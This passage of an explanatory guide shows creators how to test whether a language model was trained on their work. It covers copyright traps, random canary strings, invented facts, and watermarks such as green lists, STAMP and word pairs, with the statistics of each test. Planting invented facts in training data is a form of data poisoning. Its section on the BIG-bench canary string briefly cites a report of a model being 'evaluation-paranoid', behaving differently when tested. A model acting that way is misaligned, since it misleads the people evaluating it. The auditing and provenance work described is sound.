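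Łapacz and colleagues tested this on five image generators whose training data is public. With 1,000 pictures, the average error for four of them was between 6 and 13 percentage points, depending on the generator and the statistical method. If the true share was 30%, a typical estimate might be 20% or 40%. For the fifth, a diffusion model, the average error was 22 to 28 points, too large for the estimates to be much use. Processing the originals made the estimates for that model worse.

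The calculation took about 43 minutes on one powerful graphics processor, compared with more than 1,500 hours for an earlier method that trains an extra model. But the researchers did not test the method on collections that a developer had never used. It could therefore give an estimate of 10% even if the developer had used none of the pictures, so the photographer would need other evidence that the developer had used some of them.

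Łapacz and colleagues connect the estimate to United States fair use law, which considers how much of a copyrighted work someone used. But that usually means the portion of each photograph, not the share of a photographer's archive.

### What a small publisher could run

The computing is usually affordable. Oren and colleagues, for example, tested 65 files on a 7-billion-parameter model in under a day. The harder requirements are suitable comparison texts and access to the model:

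| Method | Material needed | Access needed | Realistic for the magazine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | Ideally 1,000 or more unused texts that closely match the published ones | Token probabilities | Rarely, because it has no matching texts |
| Dataset inference with generated text | Enough writing to train a good imitator, probably far more than 2,000 documents | Token probabilities | With a programmer's help, but it could easily miss real use |
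| Ordering test | Hundreds of items, shuffled before publication and probably copied several times | Token probabilities | Only for an unusual page |
| CatShift | About 600 texts for fine-tuning, more for testing, and a matching unused set | Generated text and fine-tuning | Affordable, but it needs matching texts |
| Usage estimation | Several hundred pictures or more | In practice, an open-weight image generator | Not for articles |

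On an open-weight model such as Llama, the magazine could try dataset inference with generated text, and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further. It can't run any of these tests on GPT-6 Astra, because the model doesn't return token probabilities and new customers can't fine-tune it. Maini and colleagues expect a trusted third party to run dataset inference in a dispute, with access that the developer doesn't give to the public. The third party would still need unused articles that match the magazine's published ones.

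## Planting traps before publication

Mapmakers used to add invented towns to their maps, because a rival's map that showed the same town had almost certainly been copied. *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained*, by Brogan and Ralton, describes how researchers at Imperial College London adapted the idea to AI. Copying is rarely as obvious in a language model's output, so a creator has to measure how familiar the trap is to the model and compare this with how familiar it would be if the model had not been trained on it.

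The sailing magazine couldn't make this comparison because it had no unused articles that matched its published ones. A creator who plants a trap generates many similar strings and publishes only one, which leaves the rest for comparison.

### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test with a known false positive rate. Suppose the boatbuilder is about to post a new essay. The procedure is:

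1. Use software to generate N strings in the same way, such as 1,000 strings of 80 random characters.
2. Draw one of them at random, with every string equally likely.
3. Make a dated record of the whole set, the draw and the planned test.
4. Publish the drawn string with the essay and keep the others private.
5. When a model comes out, compute its loss on all N strings and sort them from lowest to highest. If the published string is among the k lowest, reject the null hypothesis.

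The false positive rate is at most k/N, and the proof is short. Suppose the developer did not train on the published string s, and take any finished model f. Once the strings are sorted by f's loss, at most k of them can have a rank of k or better. The draw had no influence on f, so s is equally likely to be any of the N strings. Therefore:

Pr[rank of s ≤ k, for a given f] ≤ k/N

The limit is the same for every possible f, so it also holds for the average over all the models that training might have produced:

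False positive rate = average over f of Pr[rank of s ≤ k, for a given f] ≤ k/N

If several strings have the same loss, the tester must give them all the worst rank in the group. Otherwise, if a model gave every string the same loss, they would all rank first.

The proof doesn't depend on what else the developer used. Oddities in training don't matter either, because they would have to favour the one string that the boatbuilder drew at random. The strings don't have to be equally predictable, because the draw is no more likely to pick one that resembles common text than any other.

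With 1,000 strings and a threshold of k = 5, the false positive rate is at most 0.5%. If the published string ranks third, the p-value is 0.003. Testing more models raises the chance of at least one false positive. For 20 models, that chance is at most the sum of the separate rates, 20 × 0.5%, or 10%. This limit holds even for closely related models, such as successive versions of Llama. If the 20 results were independent, the limit would be slightly lower, at 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To keep the overall rate at or below 0.5%, the boatbuilder could use 4,000 strings and count only a first-place rank as a detection.

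The set can be very large, because the tester doesn't have to score all of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers, but the tester can compare the published one with a random sample of the others.

The proof limits only false positives. The test can still miss a developer who trained on the string if the model didn't memorise it well enough.

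### Keeping the draw fair

People are bad at choosing at random, so it is safer to pick the string from the list with a random number generator. A boatbuilder who picked a favourite might choose one that looks a little like a word, which a model could predict more easily even if it hadn't been trained on it.

The string should also mean nothing to readers. A 1930s map of New York State included an invented town called Agloe. Somebody later opened a shop there and named it the Agloe General Store, so a rival mapmaker could have learned the name by visiting rather than by copying the map. Similarly, if readers discuss a trap in a forum, a model could learn it there, and the trap would no longer prove that the model was trained on the original page. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a random-looking string that only a crawler is likely to read.

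The record needs a date earlier than the model's training. Otherwise, the boatbuilder could compute the losses first, pick the string with the lowest loss, and add it to the page afterwards. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a cryptographic commitment. The boatbuilder could do the same by putting the full record in a file and running it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The boatbuilder could then publish the code, or give it to a timestamping service, without revealing the trap, because nobody can work out the record from the code alone. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered the record.

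The file should contain all N strings, the one drawn, the pages that carry it, the scoring method and the value of k. It should also list every other trap the boatbuilder has planted, because someone who plants 200 traps and reports only the best result will often get a p-value below 0.01 by chance.

A date doesn't prove that the draw was random. A dishonest creator could run 1,000 strings through existing models, choose the one they predict best, and commit to that. It would probably rank well in later models too, even if they weren't trained on it. One remedy is to commit to a numbered list first and let a later public event, such as a lottery result, decide which string to publish. Li and colleagues instead use a trusted third party that generates each owner's set and keeps the public records, although the owner still makes the final draw. They suggest that public logs that allow additions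 but not deletions could do some of the third party's work.

### How many copies a model needs

A string that appears once on one page is very unlikely to be detectable. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) measured how much repetition is necessary by planting traps in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code.

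The researchers took 7,500 out-of-copyright books and gave each its own trap, a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They generated most of the traps with another model, Llama 2 7B, and made some close to ordinary prose and others very strange. They inserted each trap 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, between words at random places in its book. Training went through the books twice, so the model processed each copy of a trap twice.

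Without traps, the books were practically undetectable. Two earlier methods for testing whole documents had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. For the traps, Meeus and colleagues generated unused passages in the same way and tried three scores. The best overall was the model's loss divided by Llama 2's loss on the same passage:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
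| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Repeating a 25-token or 50-token trap 100 times made it almost no easier to detect. Meeus and colleagues tested whether the model failed to memorize the traps because they were unrelated to the surrounding books by also repeating a real 50-token excerpt from a book 100 times. The excerpt's AUC was 0.492, about what random guessing would give, which suggests that the traps' unrelated content wasn't the problem.

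Traps with unusual wording were easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable wording to about 0.8 for the least predictable, probably because surprising passages cause larger adjustments to the model's weights. Supplying the 100 tokens that came before the trap also helped with shorter traps, raising the AUC for 50-token traps repeated 1,000 times from 0.627 to 0.685, but it made no real difference for the longest ones.

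An AUC of 0.748 is weak evidence about any one book. In a set of 1,000 traps, a trap the model had trained on would rank about 250th on average, far outside the top five. Meeus and colleagues did not run a rank test, but an author could run one by drawing each trap at random from a recorded set.

An author with many books could also pool the results. Divide each trap's rank by N to get a number u between 0 and 1. If the developer used none of the books, u averages about 0.5, and the average over m independent draws has a standard deviation of about:

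1 / √(12m)

With 20 books, the standard deviation is 0.065. If the traps ranked about a quarter of the way down their lists on average, the pooled result would be 3.9 standard deviations below 0.5, with a p-value of about 0.00005.

The main obstacle is the amount of inserted text. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. Adding that much to the boatbuilder's 2,000-token essay would make it about 50 times as long.

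### Random strings spread across many pages

A website can spread the copies out by putting the same string on every page. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested this in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* by adding a string of random characters to the end of many documents. They then calculated a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the model's loss on that string and its average loss on strings they had not used. A more negative Z-score is stronger evidence of training.

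In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the signal grew quickly as the researchers marked more documents, but marking more than 200 added little because the loss can't fall below zero. A model that guesses evenly among 100 characters has a loss of log 100, or about 4.6, so training can lower it by at most that amount.

Longer strings continued to help after that point, because averaging over more tokens makes the unused strings' losses vary less. If the tokens were independent, quadrupling a string's length would double the Z-score.

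The team also tried marks that readers can't see. Many Latin letters have lookalikes in other alphabets. Replacing the "a" in "larch" with its Cyrillic lookalike doesn't visibly change the word, but the tokeniser may break it into unfamiliar pieces. Wei and colleagues chose 28 such substitutions. The simpler version applies one random selection of the 28 throughout the collection, giving 2²⁸ possible patterns, or about 268 million. Giving each word its own random pattern produced a stronger signal, about as strong as a random string of 20 characters.

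Lookalike letters work much less well if many publishers use them. The researchers simulated several owners who each marked 256 documents with their own secret pattern. Random strings were barely affected, because there are so many that a model can learn a few without learning the rest. But a word has only a few lookalike spellings, so the model soon learned most of them, including those an owner had held back for comparison. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with 50 owners, none of the marks was statistically detectable.

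The best evidence from a large model comes from BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. That data included hash codes that people had posted on Stack Exchange, though not as traps. These codes look random, so Wei and colleagues compared the model's loss on them with its loss on random codes of the same length. They could reliably detect codes that appeared more than about 90 times in the data. The loss on one 128-character code that appeared only 12 times was more than ten standard deviations from the average for random codes, but 32-character codes gave strong results only when they appeared more than 100 times.

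Two long codes gave weak results even though they appeared many times. Most copies of each were in a single document, so the model processed them on fewer occasions during training. This may be one reason why 90 appearances were enough for detection in BLOOM, while 100 copies of a trap inside one book did little to aid detection in CroissantLLM. BLOOM also has about 135 times as many parameters and roughly a ninth as much training text.

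The figure of 90 is a rough guide because it comes from codes that happened to be common, and the detection threshold was a Z-score of −2, equivalent to a false positive rate of just under 5%. Newer models are also trained on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 40 times as many as BLOOM's dataset contained.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same passages into the training data of two models with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other on 500 billion. The model trained on more data needed more copies to memorise a passage equally well. Larger models needed fewer copies. When the team inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion parameters had forgotten them by the end, while passages inserted in the last quarter left the strongest traces. A creator can't control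 any of these factors, so nobody can say how many copies a 2026 model would need.

If the site has 120 pages, the boatbuilder could put the same 80-character string on all of them. A positive result would show that the developer trained on material from the site, but not which pages it used. Data processing may also remove repeated strings before training, so researchers have tried traps whose copies differ slightly.

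### Traps for models that return only text

All these tests need token probabilities, which models such as GPT-6 Astra don't return. Li and colleagues designed a mark that can be detected from the model's output alone. It consists of eight groups of four invisible characters, drawn from a set of 121 Unicode characters and hidden between the words of a document. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply.

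To run the test, the owner gives the model a passage containing the cue and checks whether the invisible reply appears in the output. The owner then repeats the test with each unused mark in the same passage. The published mark passes if it produces its reply more often than the unused marks produce theirs.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on collections of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, of which 40 or 60 carried a mark. The test detected 29 of 30 marks. In more than 100,000 attempts, no model produced the reply to an unused mark. The test could still only guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1%, because it compared each published mark with 99 others.

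These results apply only to fine-tuning, where a few dozen documents can be a noticeable share of the data. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method works for pretraining. Anyone who knows about the mark can remove it by deleting the invisible characters.

Invented facts are more likely to be useful against a general chatbot, because the creator can ask it about them. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up a dish called Heritage Pie. They chose its country, meat, vegetable and fruit from lists of plausible options, and the result was an Argentinian pie with pheasant, okra and papaya. They then had a language model write many different documents about it.

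A boatbuilder could invent a fitting called the Tessick cleat and publish a description of it, with its town of origin drawn at random from a list of 50 towns and its material from a list of 50 woods, which gives 2,500 possible combinations. After a model's release, the boatbuilder would ask it 100 times where the cleat came from and 100 times what it was made of, with web search switched off. Each combination's score is the number of answers that match its town or its wood. If the published combination scores higher than all the others, the p-value is 1 in 2,500, or 0.0004. If every answer is that the cleat is unknown, all the combinations tie and the test finds nothing.

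Cui and colleagues first trained models with 160 million parameters on 100 million tokens. The invented facts became statistically detectable once the training data included 256 documents about the pie, whatever their length. Adding more details about the pie strengthened the signal. Varying the wording weakened it slightly, but made it harder for a filter to recognise the documents as copies.

The researchers then took OLMo 7B, which Ai2 had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The Z-score was −5.4 after this training and −4.6 after further training on trivia questions, so the model had kept most of what it learned. When asked about the pie in the same format as the trivia questions, it gave the right details 76.5% of the time.

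This was a very favourable test. The pie documents made up roughly 0.5% of the text in the additional training, and the model processed them near the end. The Hubble results suggest that passages leave the strongest traces at that stage. The same share of a 15-trillion-token dataset would be 75 billion tokens. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn an invented fact and repeat it after further training, but it doesn't show that a few hundred web pages would be enough to teach one to Gemini 4.

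*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five related kinds of trap, including rare words, distinctive claims and labels in computer code, and reports high AUCs for all of them. However, Weinberg generated the scores with a simulator instead of training language models, and built a difference between trained and untrained models into the simulator. The high AUCs follow from that assumption, so they are not evidence that the traps work.

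### The BIG-bench string in commercial models

At least some commercial models memorise random strings from the web. The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models that researchers published in 2022. Its files contain a fixed identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits so that developers can recognise the files and exclude them from training. The identifier has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model is extremely unlikely to produce it by guessing.

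Users have nevertheless got several models to reproduce the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training, both did so. GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 Pro reliably produced the string. A follow-up post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5 to the list.

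These are users' reports rather than controlled experiments, but the string is so long that a model without web search is unlikely to reproduce it correctly unless it was in the training data. The reports show that a developer's filters don't always remove random strings and that a model can still reproduce one after its chatbot training.

Results from the BIG-bench string are less informative about a boatbuilder's private trap. The string appears in many files, and other benchmarks and blog posts about AI testing have copied it, so a model may have processed it far more often than anything on a personal website. Because of this copying, a model that recites the string may have learned it from a blog post rather than from the BIG-bench tests.

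*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google chooses not to filter on the benchmark canary string, and looks for the text of benchmark questions instead. Other developers may filter on the string, so creators shouldn't reuse it as a trap. A developer that filters on it would discard the page. If a developer doesn't, its model will have learned the string from many other sources, so reproducing it wouldn't show that the model was trained on the creator's page.

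### Costs to readers, accessibility and search ranking

A trap has to reach the crawler without spoiling the page for readers. Meeus and colleagues admit that repeating a trap hundreds of times would be impractical for many book authors, and suggest that online publishers hide the text in the page's HTML. They put a trap in an invisible element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawling software Common Crawl uses, collected it. The software a developer later uses to extract text from the page may still discard hidden elements.

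Some ways of hiding the text cause problems for blind readers who use a screen reader, which reads pages aloud. Screen readers normally skip an element if the page's code tells the browser not to display it, but they usually read white text on a white background or text placed beyond the edge of the screen. A listener could then have to sit through 80 random characters at the end of every article. Adding the attribute aria-hidden="true" to the element tells screen readers to ignore it. Email newsletters and feed readers often discard a page's styling, so the boatbuilder should check whether the hidden text becomes visible there.

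If a lookalike Cyrillic letter replaces one of the letters in "larch", a screen reader may mispronounce the word, and a reader who searches the page for it may not find it. Search engines may also fail to show the page to people looking for larch planks. Invisible characters inside a word can cause similar problems, although Li and colleagues put theirs between words. They also point out that even an invisible mark changes the underlying file, which may be unacceptable for an official document.

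Hidden text can also look like an attempt to cheat search engines. Google's spam policies prohibit hiding text from visitors to manipulate a site's ranking. Traps have a different purpose, but an automated system might mistake them for spam, particularly if the same string appears hundreds of times on one page. None of these research teams measured how their traps affected search rankings, so a publisher that depends on search traffic should try one on a few unimportant pages first.

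Invented facts carry a different risk because they can mislead people. Someone who later asks a chatbot about the subject may get a false answer, and search engines and web archives may also collect the hidden documents. Cui and colleagues argue that ordinary visitors won't see these documents and that any harm to data quality falls only on unauthorised scrapers, but their argument doesn't account for chatbot users. A fictional cleat is fairly harmless, but someone who relies on an invented safe load for a real rope could be injured.

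The least intrusive choice for the boatbuilder is probably a visible reference code in small type at the foot of every page, with aria-hidden set. Readers are used to ignoring such codes, and a visible code gives search engines no hidden text to penalize. A developer's software may also discard the code, because many extraction programs are designed to remove text repeated at the foot of every page.

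## Watermarking the wording of a text

Watermarking can hide a signal in the wording of a text. Software that cleans web pages can discard a code at the foot of a page, but it has to keep the text's sentences. Most sentences can be worded in several ways, and software can use a secret key to influence the choice. If a developer trains a model on enough of these sentences, the model may become slightly more likely to produce the same patterns of wording, and the creator can use the key to test for them.

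### How a key changes the wording

The best-known scheme, the green-list watermark, comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Its original purpose was to help AI companies recognise text that their own models had written. A creator can use it differently, by having an open-weight model rewrite a finished work with the watermark switched on. For each new token, the software does the following:

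1. It combines the preceding tokens (usually two) with the secret key and puts them through a hash function to get a number.
2. It uses this number to split the model's vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part, usually two halves.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which makes those tokens more probable.
4. It picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

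Suppose the rewritten hull essay has reached the words "the larch", with "planks" in the green half and "boards" in the red half. The next word is then more likely to be "planks". Another key could just as easily swap the two. A reader sees only ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can recompute the split at every position and count the green tokens.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If the green half would normally have a combined probability of 50%, a δ of 1 raises it to 73%, and a δ of 4 raises it to 98%. Predictable phrases carry almost no mark. If the model gives a particular red token a 99% probability, a δ of 1 raises the chance of a green token only from 1% to 2.7%. A creator who wants a stronger mark in a short text can use a smaller green list and a larger δ, but this may distort the writing, according to the 2023 paper.

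### The trace left in a trained model

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on marked text acquires a weak version of the watermark, an effect they call radioactivity. A model trained on the rewritten essay might become slightly more likely to follow "the larch" with "planks". It would learn nothing about the green list for "the rudder" unless the marked text also contained those words, because the lists for different words are unrelated.

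The preference is therefore hard to find in a model's ordinary output, where most word sequences never appeared in the marked text. Sander and colleagues address this with a "reading mode". The tester feeds the marked text into the suspect model and checks whether the model's most probable token at each position is green. This tests the model on the word sequences where any trace should be strongest.

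In their main experiment, the researchers had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 marked instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model on various mixtures of marked and unmarked text. When 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked, reading mode gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even though the tester had no copy of the training text and used newly written marked text instead. A tester who could see only the model's answers needed about 10% of the text to be marked.

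The watermark is also easier to detect when fewer preceding tokens determine each green list. When all the fine-tuning text was marked, a test on 30,000 generated tokens gave a typical p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Short sequences recur more often in the training text, so the model has more chances to learn which tokens follow them.

### Counting green tokens

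If half the vocabulary is green and the developer did not train on the marked text, each of the model's predictions should have a 50% chance of being green. The number of green tokens among N predictions then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin. For G green tokens and a green share of γ, the distance from the expected number in standard deviations is:

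z = (G − γN) / √(N · γ · (1 − γ))

With 10,000 scored tokens, the expected count is 5,000 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. A count of 5,150 gives a z-score of 3 and a p-value of about 0.001.

The test becomes more sensitive as the text gets longer. If training raises the share of green predictions from 50% to 50.5%, a sample of 10,000 tokens should contain 5,050 green predictions, one standard deviation above the 5,000 expected by chance. A sample of a million tokens should contain 505,000, ten standard deviations above the expected number. The hull essay has only about 2,000 tokens, so at least 53.4% of the predictions would have to be green for z to reach 3.

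This calculation assumes that the scored tokens are independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. Suppose the 10,000 tokens contain only 2,500 different sequences, each appearing four times and getting the same prediction every time. The tester then has the equivalent of 2,500 coin tosses. The true standard deviation is 100, so a count of 5,150 gives a z of 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.07.

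A less obvious problem with reading mode is that the test can count green tokens that the model merely copied from earlier in the text. Sander and colleagues give the example of a marked weather forecast that contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice. The word "nice" may be there because the watermark favoured it. When the suspect model reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because the sentence appeared earlier in its input, whether or not a developer trained it on the forecast.

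The researchers therefore score each sequence only once and skip any whose opening words have already appeared in the text the model is reading. They checked these rules on a model that had never been trained on marked text. The average p-value for such a model should be 0.5. Without the rules, it was 0.053 in reading mode and below 10⁻³⁰ for generated answers, so an innocent developer would have been wrongly accused almost every time. With the rules, it was 0.46 in reading mode and 0.42 for generated answers.

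### Comparing the key with a million others

Even careful removal of repeats may not make the binomial calculation reliable. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) found signs that a particular key could interact with a particular model and text in ways the calculation does not account for.

The team's solution resembles the rank test for traps. The tester draws many other keys at random, computes the green count under each of them, and sorts all the counts from highest to lowest. If the real key is in position r among M keys:

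p = r / M

The researchers used a million keys, so the smallest possible p-value was one in a million. Using that many keys takes little extra computation, because the model's predictions stay the same and only the green lists change.

The comparison is slightly less clean than it is for traps, because the creator used only the real key to rewrite the text. The tester still has to skip repeated phrases, since otherwise the copying in the weather example would raise the count for only the real key.

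For their experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 1,500 documents about invented people and events, and a model design with 1.7 billion parameters. Their largest runs used about 10 billion training tokens. Each marked run included half of the documents, about 500,000 tokens, so a single pass over them made up 0.005% of the training text. Some runs started from scratch, while others continued the training of an existing model:

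| Passes over the marked text | Share of training tokens | Typical p-value, trained from scratch | Typical p-value, continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.08% | 0.000001 | 0.0002 to 0.007 |

The ranges cover different schedules for adding the marked text, and each p-value is a geometric average of two runs with different keys. After one pass, the results were indistinguishable from those for models trained on the unmarked originals. Detection was clear only when the team trained a model from scratch and repeated the marked text eight or sixteen times. Posting an article on eight websites might not give the magazine eight passes, because developers try to remove duplicates.

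The p-values in the right-hand column overstate the evidence, because one of the two keys scored unusually high even on models that had never been trained on marked text. The randomisation test doesn't rule this out, because its false positive rate is an average over all the keys a creator might draw. About 5% of keys will score in the top 5% on a given model by luck, and a creator who draws one may get the same false positive from every closely related model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest trying a key on existing models before publication and replacing it if it scores high. The two keys behaved much more alike in the models trained from scratch, so the problem probably came from the existing model's earlier training.

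How a developer arranges the data also affects the result. Training software often joins several documents into one long block. When the researchers tested the marked documents in the same blocks they had used for training, the signal became much stronger. For a model trained from scratch for eight passes, the estimated p-value fell from between 0.0001 and 0.0005 to 10⁻³⁰ or less. A creator can't reproduce this, because nobody outside the company knows which documents shared a block.

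Tests based on ordinary loss did better on the same documents. They nearly always identified the models that had been trained on a collection, often after a single pass, although each large experiment had only two models of each kind to compare. But they need token probabilities and comparable unused documents, which the sailing magazine doesn't have, and the most powerful tests also need reference models. The watermark test needs only the model's most probable next token at each position, though even that is hard to get from a commercial chatbot.

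### STAMP: one public version and several private ones

STAMP tries to combine the sensitivity of loss with a fair comparison text. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, describe this procedure:

1. Have an open-weight model rewrite each document several times, using a green-list watermark with a different key for each version.
2. Publish one version and keep the others private.
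3. When a model comes out, compute its perplexity on every version. For each document i, subtract the average for the private versions from the figure for the public one to get a difference dᵢ.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is below zero. For n documents with an average difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is t = d̄ / (s / √n).

A strongly negative t means the model predicts the public wording better than the other versions. Pairing the versions removes most of the variation between documents, because it compares each document only with other versions of itself.

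The author's original text can't serve as one of the private versions. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple word-counting classifier could separate originals from rewrites with an AUC above 0.8 for four of the five collections they checked. When the classifier had to separate public rewrites from private ones, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.57.

The researchers tested STAMP by further training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens. The training text included four sets of 1,000 exam-style questions, each set appearing once and making up less than 0.001% of the text. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Rewrites without the watermark gave p-values roughly 20 to 200 times higher, although the paper's text reports at least a hundredfold improvement in every case.

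Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not detect marked text from its green count after one pass, even though the text made up a larger share of the training data than it did here. A green count records only whether the model's top prediction falls in the right half of the vocabulary, whereas perplexity reflects how well the model has memorized every token of the published wording. Their loss-based tests also often worked after one pass.

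Rastogi and colleagues also tested STAMP on material closer to what a magazine publishes. They rewrote 500 abstracts of research papers and 44 posts from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, then trained the Pythia model on them. The p-value was about 10⁻¹² for the abstracts and 0.002 for the newsletter. They treated each paragraph of the newsletter as a separate observation, which may make the second result look stronger than it is. The paper calls these "real-world" case studies, but the researchers trained the model themselves and did not catch a developer using anybody's work.

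The test's stated false positive rate has proved unreliable. Huang and colleagues applied STAMP to models that had not been trained on the marked text, using 1,000 random combinations of keys. At a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate on one set of exam questions was 15.8%.

The cause is that all the documents share the same few keys. If the public key happens to favour words that are already likely under a model, it slightly lowers the perplexity of every public document. The t-test treats these small differences as independent evidence, although they all come from the same random choice of key. The original version of STAMP also limits the influence of the most extreme 5% of differences. Huang and colleagues found that this moved the average below zero, which counts as evidence of training, and raised the false positive rate above the stated level for every model and dataset they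 tried.

Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their check was much more thorough than the original one. Rastogi and colleagues had found no false positives in 30 tests on untrained models, but those tests covered only six collections and reused the same rewrites on five models. Even if the real false positive rate were 15.8%, six independent tests would produce no false positives about 36% of the time.

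The magazine could avoid much of this problem by using new keys for each article, which STAMP allows, and randomly choosing each article's public version separately. A key that happened to suit the model would then affect only one article. The magazine should also leave out the adjustment for extreme values.

### Secret pairs of words

STAMP needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra. Huang and colleagues designed a watermark that needs only the text a model generates. The watermark makes certain pairs of words appear together unusually often across a collection of texts.

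The creator first lists the words that appear in many of the documents, leaving out the most common. Huang and colleagues used about 450 words, which make roughly 100,000 possible pairs, and drew 250 of those pairs at random as the key. Suppose one pair is "harbour" and "narrow". If an article contains "harbour" but not "narrow", a language model adds "narrow" where it fits naturally. If it doesn't fit anywhere, the model may replace "harbour" with a synonym. After several rounds of editing, the two words appear together more often and separately less often. Any capable chatbot can make these edits, whereas a green-list watermark requires control over the rewriting model's choice of each token.

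To test a suspect model, the creator has it write thousands of short texts of the same kind. For each of the 100,000 pairs, the creator measures how strongly the two words appear together in those texts and subtracts the same measure for the original, unmarked collection. A pair counts as raised if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. If the developer did not train on the marked collection, the secret pairs should be no more likely to be raised than the others.

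The p-value comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items from a bag without putting them back. If K of the N possible pairs are raised, and the key contains d pairs, the probability that at least X secret pairs are raised by luck is:

p = Σ C(K, j) · C(N − K, d − j) / C(N, d), summed over j from X to d

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs are raised. A key of 250 pairs should contain 12 or 13 of them by chance. If it contains 25, the p-value is just under 0.001.

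This guarantee is stronger than the one the green count provides. As with a trap, it relies only on the creator's random draw, so it holds even if the model's texts aren't independent or some words naturally go together. Huang and colleagues checked the calculation with 1,000 random keys on each of two unmarked models, and the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the stated level.

They then tried to detect three sets of 1,000 exam-style questions in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on each set with five different keys, for a total of 60 runs, and collected 20,000 generated questions per test. At a threshold of 0.05, they detected the watermark in 58 of the 60 runs. Looking for a green-list watermark in the models' generated text worked in only 10 runs.

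All of these results come from fine-tuning, with three passes over the marked questions. Huang and colleagues did not test pretraining. When they mixed in other text so that the marked questions made up only 3.3% of the total, they could still detect the watermark in all four models. At 0.7%, only the two larger models had median p-values below 0.05. A sailing magazine's articles might reach that share if a developer fine-tuned a small model on boating articles, but they would be a far smaller part of the pretraining data for GPT-6 Astra.

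The magazine would also have to choose its prompts carefully. The researchers had watermarked exam-style questions, so they asked the models for exam-style questions. If the magazine asked a chatbot for 20,000 articles about boats, the answers would reflect everything else the chatbot had learned about boats, and any effect of the magazine's word pairs might be too small to measure.

### SPECTRA, LexiMark and TRACE

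*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to mark the wording of a text, called SPECTRA. A language model writes several paraphrases of each document, and an older model, released before the document was written, gives each paraphrase a membership score. The creator publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's. Training on the published paraphrase should make it more familiar to a model, so the creator later scores both versions with the suspect model and checks whether the gap between the scores differs from the gap in the older model.

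Shetty and colleagues report that SPECTRA could detect collections of 500 texts after continued training on 5 billion tokens, although each collection was less than 0.001% of the training text. The p-values for used and unused texts differed by a factor of at least a billion. But the test assumes that a suspect model not trained on the texts would respond to the paraphrases in the same way as the older model. A newer model might assign higher probabilities to machine-written prose in general, and the test has no random draw that would let the creator rule this out.

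*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) changes less of the text. It replaces a few of the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms, such as "sluggish" for "lazy". The researchers expect a model to memorise surprising words more readily, which would make ordinary membership inference work better. In their experiments, six marked records were enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. However, LexiMark has no secret alternative versions to compare with the published one, so the magazine would still need matching articles that no developer could have used.

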